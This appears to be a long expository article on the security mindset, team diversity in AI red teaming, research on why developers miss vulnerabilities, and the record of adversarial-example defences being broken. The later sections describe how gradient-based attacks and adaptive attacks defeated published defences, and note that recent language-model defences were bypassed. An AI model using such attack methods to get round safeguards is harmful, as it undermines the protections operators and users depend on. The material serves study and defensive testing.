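# Cognitive diversity and the attacker's mindset in AI development teams

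## What is the attacker's mindset, and what counts as cognitive diversity?

The attacker's mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail or use it in ways its makers did not intend. Security specialists also call it the security mindset, or adversarial thinking. Cognitive diversity means differences within a group in knowledge, experience and ways of approaching a problem. Both are relevant when AI companies decide whom to recruit to attack their models before release.

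At a car dealership's service desk, a customer gives the attendant her last name and drives away in her car. Someone who built that service and wants to know whether it works will be satisfied, because the right customer got the right car quickly and without paperwork. Someone with the attacker's mindset asks what else the attendant can be talked into, and realizes that anyone who knows the last name of a person whose car is in for service can probably leave with that car.

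A student on a computer-security course at the University of Washington noticed this when she picked up her own car. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier retold her story in a *Wired* essay, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), now better known by the title on his own site, *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves "thinking about how things can be made to fail". A person with this mindset notices weaknesses but need not exploit them. Whether the dealership should tighten its procedure depends on its liability and insurance, which Schneier treated as a matter of domain expertise. He guessed that such expertise is much easier to teach than the mindset, though researchers still dispute whether a single security mindset exists.

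Schneier's other example is a toy company that sold ant farms without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card that came in the box, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to the essay, considers why this matters when a package of ordinary ants hurts nobody. The company had assumed, without checking, that whoever fills in the card lives at the address on it. An attacker who finds an unchecked assumption can look for something worse to do with it.

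Several readers who commented on Schneier's essay thought he had been unfair to engineers, who routinely study failure. One pointed to Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which was required reading in that reader's first year of engineering school. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, drew a better distinction between engineers and security people. Engineers mostly ask about failures that nobody intends, such as a load above the design limit, a flood that softens the soil, or lightning on a power line, while security people ask about failures arranged by an intelligent opponent who looks for the weak point. Cahalan added that accidents are often far more likely than malice, so preventing them may deserve more of the budget. AI developers need to ask about both kinds of failure, since a chatbot can mislead an honest user without any attacker being involved.

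### Vulnerabilities, threat models and red teams

Here, a flaw is any behaviour of a system that its makers would want to fix, whether or not it concerns security. For example, the dealership's attendant might misspell customers' names on invoices. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make the system do what it should not, such as the attendant releasing a car after checking only a last name.

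A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and what the owner does about each threat. The dealership's might be a few lines long. It needs to protect the customers' cars. One possible attacker is a thief who has overheard a name in the waiting room and goes to the desk at closing time, when the attendant is busy. The dealership could issue numbered tickets, or accept the risk and insure against it. A second reader might notice that this threat model leaves out an employee who copies keys.

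A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system so that its owner learns of the flaws before anyone else exploits them. According to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, red teaming differs from other testing because the team imitates a realistic adversary. Red teaming therefore depends on the threat model, and a team that imitates the wrong adversary may report nothing useful.

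### From war games to chatbots

Accounts differ on why red teams are called red. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) attributes it to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet side.

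Armies also used such groups to argue against their own side's assumptions. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge the prevailing view. The US Army later founded a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own plans in a similar way. Majumdar and colleagues regard questioning assumptions as the original purpose of red teaming, and complain that AI companies have reduced red teaming to looking for faults in finished models.

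Computer security adopted the practice of playing the enemy. In the 1980s, according to the same source, the US National Security Agency began having independent evaluators pose as attackers of classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of outside experts for similar work. After the September 2001 attacks, the exercises expanded to include breaking into buildings and tricking staff.

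*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, later recommended red teaming for AI and listed open questions about it. One was what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one. A developer can use its own engineers as the red team if the overlap is large, but has to find other people if it is small.

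Few people in AI outside military and security circles knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, such as discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". President Trump has since rescinded the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, kept very similar wording in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.

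By then, the term "red teaming" had broadened. It now covers both coaxing a chatbot into an insulting answer and stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Feffer and colleagues surveyed the literature and the public record of industry exercises and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or what would count as success.

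### How attacking a model differs from testing software

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the chatbot answers correctly. A nurse may call the answer helpful, while a suicide-prevention counsellor may call it a failure, and no one can tell from the transcript alone which of them is right. Conventional red teams look mainly for harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or reputation, but generative AI can also do psychological and social harm to its users. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about such harms, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. The purpose of a test also depends on who runs it. A company with a product to sell may worry about false answers and banned content, as CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* points out, while a national-security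 body may care only about harm to society as a whole.

Automated red teaming still depends on human judgement. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a process in which an attacker model produces attacks against the target model being tested, and a judge model classifies each attack as successful or not. Whoever builds or instructs the judge decides in advance what counts as harm, and a mistake there will affect every result.

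An AI model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, whereas ordinary security tests rely on the same input giving the same output. A tester can still send a prompt a hundred times and count how often the attack works. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* therefore goes too far when it concludes that standard methods cannot produce a repeatable attack at all. The count gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought. This differs from coverage, which is how much of the range of possible flaws a test has explored. A team that succeeds nine times in ten with one trick has a high success rate but may have very poor coverage.

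Many vulnerabilities in conventional software come from an isolated mistake, such as a form that accepts input without checking it, and a reviewer can correct the faulty line. Nobody wrote the rules inside a language model line by line. Its developer may publish principles for its behaviour, but no list can settle the right answer to every question a user could ask, so testers often have to decide what the specification should have been while they are testing against it. This difference from older software is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues mention that some ordinary programs are also closed to inspection, and that Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general fix either.

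Some argue that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of the older security practice. Attackers take the weakest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. Others answer that AI is different in kind, and that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for deciding who should be on the team, because both sides accept that some failures of AI systems are hard to recognise without knowledge that security testers do not usually have.

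### What people mean by a diverse team

A red team's composition is the number of people on it and their skills, professions and backgrounds. People who call a red team "diverse" may be referring to its members' ways of thinking, demographic traits or professions, and they often do not say which.

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan who builds mathematical models of group problem-solving, gives the clearest account of cognitive diversity. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) divides it into perspectives and heuristics. A perspective is a way of representing the possible solutions to a problem, and it determines which solutions are next to each other. In Page's example, a cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it, and uses that instead. If the spice rack had been arranged by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon.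 A heuristic is a method of searching for solutions. For example, two engineers who want to speed up an assembly line find different improvements because one breaks the tasks into smaller ones and the other changes their order.

Both ideas apply to attacks. One tester may sort the things a chatbot should refuse by subject, and work through weapons, then fraud, then self-harm. Another may sort them by the form of the request, and try a poem, then a translation, then a question spread over ten messages. The second tester will find failures that the first would miss. Page adds that a perspective has to contain information relevant to the problem, a condition that enthusiasts tend to leave out. For example, thinking about the weight of a car's parts helps to improve its fuel efficiency, but thinking about their colour probably doesn't.

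Demographic diversity, which Page calls identity diversity, means differences in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age or nationality. Page treats it as "conceptually distinct" from cognitive diversity but says the two often go together, because people's ways of seeing a problem come from their training, practice and life experience. In an interview for Michigan Alumnus' *Office Hours*, he went further and said that a team without identity diversity "can be only so cognitively diverse". For example, a tester who speaks a regional dialect may use knowledge from her background to catch an insult in a model's output that every other tester reads as harmless. Demographic traits are therefore a stand-in for what people know and how they think, and how good a stand-in they are depends on the system and the flaw.

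Page's definition of cognitive diversity includes what people know, so professional expertise, or trained knowledge of a field, is only one part of it. Six machine-learning engineers from six countries may have taken much the same courses and share a blind spot, a kind of flaw that they regularly miss even though they know enough to recognise it. A pharmacist, a fraud investigator and a schoolteacher who grew up on the same street differ little on a demographic form but would think to ask a chatbot very different things. Two security testers with identical certificates can still approach an attack quite differently.

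These distinctions matter because evidence about one kind of diversity may not apply to another. A finding that a team of mixed professions outperformed a team of engineers would not show that a team of mixed nationalities would do the same. Recruiters can learn a candidate's nationality from a form and profession from a CV, but ways of thinking are much harder to observe, and researchers have not agreed on how to define them. In their multidisciplinary review, *Cognitive Diversity in Teams*, Mello and Rentsch (2015) complained that definitions varied so widely that it was hard to compare results. Feffer and colleagues' checklist for planning a red-teaming exercise has separate questions about the team's demographic make-up, its range of subject expertise and its possible blind spots.

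NIST's Generative AI Profile is less careful to separate demographic traits from professional training. It states that the quality of a red team's results is "related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself". It then recommends "demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse" teams to find flaws in the varied settings where people will use the system, and calls for domain expertise and an awareness of social and cultural context. The passage treats the two as if the same evidence would support both, and it cites no evidence for either.

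NIST released the profile in July 2024 as a companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. The profile remains on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Researchers can still test the claim, provided they first decide what "quality" means. A varied team might find more flaws than a uniform one. It might also find the same number of flaws but different ones, and a simple count would miss that difference.

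## Why do people who build systems overlook ways to break them?

A bank's login page shows "Authentication failed" when a visitor enters a username that does not exist, and "Login failed" when the username is real but the password is wrong. The page lets customers in and keeps strangers out, but anyone who compares the two messages can learn which usernames belong to real accounts and try passwords on only those. A programmer who knows about password guessing may still approve this code. Researchers attribute such oversights partly to how people think while they work and partly to what their employers reward.

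### Attention to the task in hand

Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, showed this login page and five other vulnerable pieces of code to 47 people. They suspected that programmers overlook vulnerabilities because working memory holds only a few things at once. A programmer trying to make a feature work and run fast relies on mental shortcuts that cover the usual cases, but vulnerabilities mostly lie in unusual ones.

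About 60% of the participants worked as developers in industry, and most of the others were students. Two-thirds had never taken a security class. The researchers told the participants the study was about how developers think about programming in general. On the first two pieces of code, participants answered routine questions about what the code did and made a small change, such as letting a visitor log in as a guest. On the next two, the researchers added a hint by asking whether the code could produce unexpected results. On the last two, they said the code had a security flaw and asked where it was. Graders marked each answer from 0 to 2.

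Mean accuracy was 0.31 without a cue, 0.90 with the hint and 1.10 when participants knew there was a flaw. Even then, they earned only a little over half the available marks. They did best on SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. They did worst on a Python function that failed to check whether a website was genuine.

However, everyone met the three conditions in the same order. By the time the researchers announced a flaw, participants had practised on four pieces of code and had twice answered questions about unexpected results, so practice or growing suspicion may explain some of the improvement. Tiredness would have made them do worse. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the published statistics, only 19 or 20 of the 47 people were included in this comparison. Nobody had asked about security problems in the first two tasks,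 so some participants may have noticed one and not thought it worth mentioning.

In *Security Responses in Software Development*, Lopez, Sharp and colleagues describe a series of experiments with similar results. Students, freelancers and professional developers did not store passwords securely unless someone explicitly asked them to.

Ignorance explains only some of these failures. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, 25 of 47 participants (53%) said they were familiar with a vulnerability but had not connected it with the code in front of them. Seventeen (36%) knew of one but left it in the code when they had a chance to change it. The 53% may overstate how often people fail to use what they know, because 17 of those 25 had missed the problem with the login page. They may have known what password guessing is without having learned that two different error messages make it easier.

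Many developers consider security even when nobody mentions it. In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, Rauf, Lopez and colleagues (2022) asked 124 freelancers to review two pieces of code and say what they noticed, what they would improve and why. Without being prompted, 44% raised security explicitly. On the two vulnerabilities that a security-training company had planted in the code, 31% scored anything. That rose to 56% when the researchers also counted six others, which they had added because the nine people in a pilot study kept noticing problems that nobody had planted. Researchers who mark only the flaws they had in mind will therefore underestimate what developers see. The 56% is a generous figure, though, because it includes people who proposed a secure change for some other reason, such as tidier code.

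### Ordinary inputs and trusted components

Sixteen of the 47 participants in the 2014 experiment said that developers plan for common cases. One said that developers constantly hear how clumsy users are, but "we do not tend to think of the user as evil". A developer who expects clumsy users will make sure the program can handle an empty field or a date in the wrong format, but may not guard against a database command typed into the surname field, because clumsy users rarely enter one.

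Fourteen participants mentioned developers' trust in components written by other people. Programmers use such components through an application programming interface (API), a set of ready-made functions that a program can call. The C function strcpy, for example, copies text from one place in memory to another without checking that it fits, and programmers have known for decades that attackers can exploit this. One participant explained that developers assume strcpy is safe because it comes with the standard library and is "not called unsafe_strcpy or anything".

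This trust saves a lot of effort and is often justified. Security experts recommend using an established payment service instead of writing one. But developers may pick a component without considering its security. Many of the freelancers whom Rauf and colleagues studied suggested ready-made components, and the researchers reported that 64% of them did so for reasons other than security, such as saving time.

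*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how often developers misread code that uses a risky function. Each of 129 Python developers, 91 of them professionals, received six short programs from a set of 22. Four of the six used a function known to cause vulnerabilities. One program asked the user for a filename and reported whether the file existed. It used an old version of Python's input function, which runs whatever the user types as code, so an attacker could enter a command instead of a filename and take over the machine. Participants described what each program would do and answered a multiple-choice question about its behaviour. They could look things up, and nobody told them the study was about security.

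The Python developers solved 74% of the ordinary puzzles but only 36% of those that hid a vulnerability. *API Blindspots*, by Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, reported an earlier test of the same kind, in which 109 Java developers solved 46% of the ordinary puzzles and 29% of those with a vulnerability. The Python developers did not rate the puzzles with vulnerabilities as any harder, less clear or less familiar than the ordinary ones, so they seem not to have sensed that they should slow down.

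Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show why people went wrong. Some may have missed the danger, while others may have known about it and found the function's behaviour hard to follow. The safe and dangerous puzzles were also different programs, so they may have differed in other ways. In Python, the gap between them was widest for the simplest programs and disappeared for the most complex, while in Java it grew with complexity. The researchers speculate that Python developers take less care when code looks easy, but that would not explain the Java result.

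### Experience and security training

In both the Python and the Java samples, neither years of programming nor technical skill predicted how many of the dangerous puzzles a developer solved. Brun and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may be overconfident, but they did not test this. They also left security training out of the analysis, so their result applies only to general programming experience.

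In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelancers. Six hid a vulnerability, and the odds of solving one of these were 0.28 times the odds of solving an ordinary one. A developer who would solve an ordinary puzzle 75% of the time would solve one with a hidden vulnerability about 46% of the time. The paper describes this effect as larger than the one in the study being replicated, but the corresponding figure for Brun and colleagues' Python developers was 0.17, a bigger drop. The exact size of the effect does not mean much, because there were only two ordinary puzzles for comparison.

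Neither programming experience nor security knowledge predicted the freelancers' scores, but with only 37 people, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Ivory and colleagues simulated more participants from their data and estimated that reliably detecting an effect would take 144 people for programming experience and about 1,500 for security experience. They had also turned away 89 of 126 applicants, some for lack of suitable experience, which narrowed the range of ability they could compare. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of experience, but their simulation suggested a small benefit from Python experience.

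Another problem with the data is that the freelancers may have used AI to answer some of the test questions. The researchers wanted to know whether people who think before accepting an intuitive answer find more vulnerabilities. They measured this with questions such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say ten cents, but the answer is five. In the sample that first took the three-question version of this test, 17% answered everything correctly, compared with 78% of the freelancers. The researchers had not told the freelancers to avoid AI tools, and when they tried their own seven questions on ChatGPT, it answered six correctly.

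If the freelancers used AI on this test, their scores do not measure how reflective they were. That does not directly affect their reports of how long they had been programming. But some of them may also have used AI on the code puzzles. Their puzzle scores would then partly measure the AI's ability, which would hide any benefit of experience.

Oliveira and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who had taken security classes scored higher in the 2014 experiment. The correlation was about 0.31 among 40 people (p = 0.050), at the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who took the classes may already have been more interested in security. Rauf and colleagues found no significant link between attention to security and familiarity with OWASP's list of web vulnerabilities. However, 9 of the 66 people who claimed to know the list appeared to have copied it from the internet.

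There is fairly good evidence, from more than 200 developers working in two languages, that general programming experience does little. Whether security training helps is still uncertain, and Ivory and colleagues' study is too small to be strong evidence that it doesn't. Contests such as Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which teams attack one another's programs, show skill more directly. Training may help only when people remember it at the right moment. Consistent with this, the only mental ability that predicted success among Brun and colleagues' Python developers was recalling a list of words after a delay, but they tested several abilities, so the result could be due to chance.

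### Tests that confirm

Developers also test their code, and a good test should reveal what they missed when reading it, but people tend to choose tests they expect to succeed.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

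A student who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might try 10, 12, 14 and then 50, 52, 54. Both fit, and the student becomes confident in a rule that is too narrow. Trying 6, 4, 2 does not help, because it breaks both the student's rule and Wason's. The student needs a set such as 1, 2, 10, which breaks the student's rule but fits Wason's.

Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. They had tried eight sets on average, while those who got it wrong had tried fewer than four. The successful students mostly proposed sets that conflicted with their earlier ideas. The others proposed roughly four sets that agreed with their ideas for every one that did not. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

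Software testers do much the same. Suppose a form should accept ages from 18 to 120. A tester can confirm that it works by entering 25 and 60, but to find out how it fails she has to try minus 5, a word, or a number ten thousand digits long. In *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues reviewed their own studies and found that people ran about four times as many tests meant to show that a program worked as tests that challenged it. Expertise seemed to reduce the imbalance without removing it. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they made one up and still mostly ran tests that agreed with it. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports the same tendency in two experiments with testers of varying expertise.

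Testers seem to get their ideas from the specification. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) asked people to talk aloud while they tested, and concluded that the specification drove the hypotheses they thought of checking. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined an experiment with three replications, and also found that testers favoured cases consistent with the specification.

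A ratio of four to one is not in itself a mistake, because somebody has to check that a form accepts valid ages. Wason also designed his task so that people who looked only for confirmation would almost certainly go wrong. His task is still a good model for vulnerabilities, because a vulnerable program often does everything in its specification but, like Wason's rule, also allows more than the person testing it supposes. Looking for confirmation appears to do harm in practice too. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the field, cites two studies that link confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished products.

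Farris and Revlin, in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. A programmer who tests her own code is checking her own idea of how it behaves. A colleague who didn't help write the code may find it easier to attack, although Farris and Revlin studied reasoning problems, not software.

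### Optimism about one's own work

Ivory and colleagues also asked their freelancers how likely an average developer was to leave each of five common vulnerabilities in a program, and later how likely they themselves were to do so. A score of 100 meant that a freelancer expected to do as well as others. The average was 125.84, and the lowest was 95. Some of this confidence may have been reasonable, since the researchers had picked these people for their competence, but it is hard to believe that almost nobody was worse than average.

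However, optimism did not predict how well they did on the puzzles. In one analysis, the odds of a correct answer rose by 23% for each point of confidence in that answer on a ten-point scale. That link disappeared in another analysis that included their ratings of difficulty, effort and familiarity. In *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of this study, Ivory (2025) reports a complex relationship between optimism, reflective thinking and awareness of risk.

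Developers seem to think well of their own security, but none of these studies shows that this makes them miss vulnerabilities. That confidence might do its harm earlier, when a developer decides that a piece of code does not need a review. Studies that use puzzles cannot detect this, because every participant has already agreed to look at the code.

### Pay and deadlines

Developers who are able to find vulnerabilities may have no reason to look for them. Six of the 47 participants in the 2014 experiment mentioned money. One said that developers "are measured and paid for the features delivered without functionality bugs". Another said that colleagues cannot easily see the benefit of safer code, which may come only in the long run.

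Oliveira and colleagues connect these remarks with an argument that the security researcher Ross Anderson made in 2001. The company that could protect a system is often not the one that suffers when protection fails. If a company releases an app early and thieves then steal its customers' data, the company keeps the advantage of being first, but the customers suffer much of the damage.

Work schedules can have a similar effect without anyone deciding to neglect security. At one of the two British companies where Lopez and colleagues observed developers, teams worked in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for planned product work and two for fixes and checking that existing features still worked. A developer who wanted to spend a week attacking the product would have had to take that time from one of these periods. Lopez and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers ignored recommended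 security practices because they found them burdensome.

Researchers have tested one part of this explanation, deadlines, by experiment. In the combined results of Salman and colleagues, time pressure significantly increased testers' preference for cases that agreed with the specification, though *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) notes that the group had earlier found no significant effect. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which manual testers under pressure found fewer defects overall but more per hour, so measuring only the hourly rate would make the deadline look helpful.

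Concern for other people might motivate developers where pay does not. Rauf and colleagues tested this idea in the experiment with 124 freelancers. Before the code review, they asked one group to think of themselves as members of the developer community and another as individuals, while a third served as a control. They expected the first group to take more care over security, to protect other developers. The groups' scores did not differ significantly. But the exercise had not made the first group identify more strongly with other developers. On a seven-point questionnaire scale, that group averaged 5.6 and the other two 5.9. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a sense of community makes developers more careful.

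People can overlook vulnerabilities without any pressure from an employer. In the 2014 experiment, participants had no time limit and nobody paid them by the feature, yet they missed most of the flaws until the researchers gave them a cue. Their scores then rose although their reward stayed the same. Even allowing for the fixed order of the tasks, this is good evidence that attention matters in its own right, and it is the reason to expect some benefit from prompts and checklists.

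Incentives may still explain where the habit comes from. Someone who has spent ten years earning praise for features that work will probably bring the same priorities to a researcher's puzzle. This could explain why general experience helped so little in Brun and colleagues' study, since people get little practice at finding vulnerabilities in a job that rarely rewards it. Incentives are also the better explanation when a developer sees a flaw and leaves it alone. The 17 people who knew of a vulnerability but did not remove it may have failed to notice it or decided that fixing it was not their job. The published figures do not distinguish between the two.

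The incentive explanation has weaker evidence than the cognitive one, mainly because researchers have tested it less. Apart from the experiments on time pressure, it rests on what developers say about their work and on economic reasoning. None of the code-reading experiments varied what participants could earn by finding a flaw.

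## Do AI developers share this blind spot?

AI developers also write ordinary software, and nothing suggests that they are less likely than other programmers to overlook ways of breaking it. Machine learning may even strengthen this habit, because the field judges models mainly by their average performance. By that measure, an image classifier that labels 95% of test images correctly beats one that labels 90% correctly, but an attacker looks for one image that the better classifier still gets wrong.

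### Average performance and the worst case

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10 million ordinary inputs, and its developer tests it on 100,000 inputs picked at random. The chance that at least one test reveals a failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000, or about 1%, so the developer will almost certainly see a perfect score. If people then send the chatbot a billion inputs a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers every day. The developer would have to run about 30 million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release.

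None of those users is trying to cause trouble, whereas an attacker chooses her inputs to cause it. If one request almost works, she can reword it and try again, so she may quickly find a failure that random tests would almost never hit. A developer can therefore measure the average accurately and still learn very little about the worst case.

Averages can mislead even when a test includes attacks. If one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, a researcher who tests the attacks separately will report 50% accuracy against each, but an attacker who can try both will fool the classifier on every image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore suggest scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

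### Defences that passed their authors' own tests

Research on image classifiers provides the clearest record of AI experts misjudging attackers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. To make one, an attacker with access to the model calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. She then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, repeating this until the label changes.

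Many researchers published defences against this, along with tests in which they worked. Other researchers then tried adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, and defeated them all. Six did much worse than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know that a detector existed. Three of the ten used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. On small images of handwritten digits, two of these caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them. An attacker who took either one into account succeeded every time and had to alter the images only slightly more.

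The researchers who developed these methods had often tested them only against weak attacks. A common choice was the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors had designed to demonstrate a property of neural networks, not as a strong attack. Carlini and Wagner remarked that their advice on testing might seem obvious, but that most of the papers followed none of it.

Even a skilled attacker can give up too early. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack for a detector that relied on randomness in the network, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They worked out why, changed the quantity the attack optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. The detector did force attackers to make larger changes to the images, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the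 ten they had not completely broken.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine depended on obfuscated gradients. These defences stopped attacks that follow the gradient by giving them nothing useful to follow, but the classifier was no harder to fool once an attacker found a way round this. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two defences performed as claimed.

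One of the defences that failed converted the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. A tiny change in brightness usually alters none of them, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Combined with another defence, it was reported to be 80% accurate under attack. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the thermometer to calculate the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. The original results had contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%. Someone trying to prove the defence wrong would probably have asked why attackers without access to the defended model had done better than attackers who had it.

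Other researchers thought of a stronger attack but dismissed it. Their defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. They tested it against an attack that covered a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, and wrote that an attack covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random samples of the patterns, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

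The better known of the two defences that held up was adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error small, or

min_θ E[ℓ(x, y; θ)],

where x is an image, y its correct label and ℓ a measure of error. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

min_θ E[max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)].

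Developers cannot calculate the inner maximum exactly, so they estimate it by attacking their own model throughout training. The resulting classifier still got only 47% of images right under attack, which looks poor beside the 80% reported in the thermometer paper. The other surviving defence had also been tested against a strong attack in its own paper, which reported only 16% accuracy. A researcher who attacks her own work thoroughly may therefore end up with a less impressive paper.

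By 2020, researchers had heard the criticism. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose authors had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them at least partly. Many authors had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without considering how it should change. Some had designed their attack to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the classifier, so the attack could fail even if it maximised that quantity perfectly. All but one of the groups acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

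Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not show what share of all defences would fail. But they did not drop any defence that proved hard to break. Their attacks used tools that specialists already knew, and were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. The developers had the knowledge to find these flaws, so missing them was a blind spot.

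The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

These results show that experts' tests of their own defences are unreliable, but they do not explain why. The people who built the defences knew about attackers, who were the subject of their papers. They may have had trouble imagining how their own idea could fail, or a conference deadline and a result they liked may have discouraged further testing. The researchers who broke the defences had the opposite incentive, because they had a paper to publish only if the attack worked. They were also a small group, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four studies. Either attacking well is a rare skill or few people have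 chosen to do it.

### What practitioners say about attackers

Interviews suggest that many people who build machine learning products think about attackers much less than these researchers do. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. At each one, they asked for the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

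Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already safe against such attacks because large companies had released them. C programmers trust strcpy in much the same way. The sample probably made the industry look better than it was, since 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their systems and mark where someone might attack them. Seven doubted that real attackers would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked on medical software, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling it. Four said the danger was someone else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. Of the 14 participants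 who listed their companies' goals for AI, 13 included performance and six included security.

The same people worried about ordinary security threats, such as stolen passwords and unsafe software libraries, and could name their protections against them. They therefore had some of the attacker's mindset but failed to apply it to the model. One participant, whose company let users upload images, realised that some might try to slip harmful ones past the system. He had not seen much of this so far and concluded that it was "not really a concern".

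That judgement may have been sensible. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that practitioners worried little because harmful attacks on models were still rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that conventional threats such as stolen computing resources concerned them more. But one of the 15 interviewees, who worked in cybersecurity, had already seen criminals commit fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems. He thought the criminals had probably never heard of the research on the subject.

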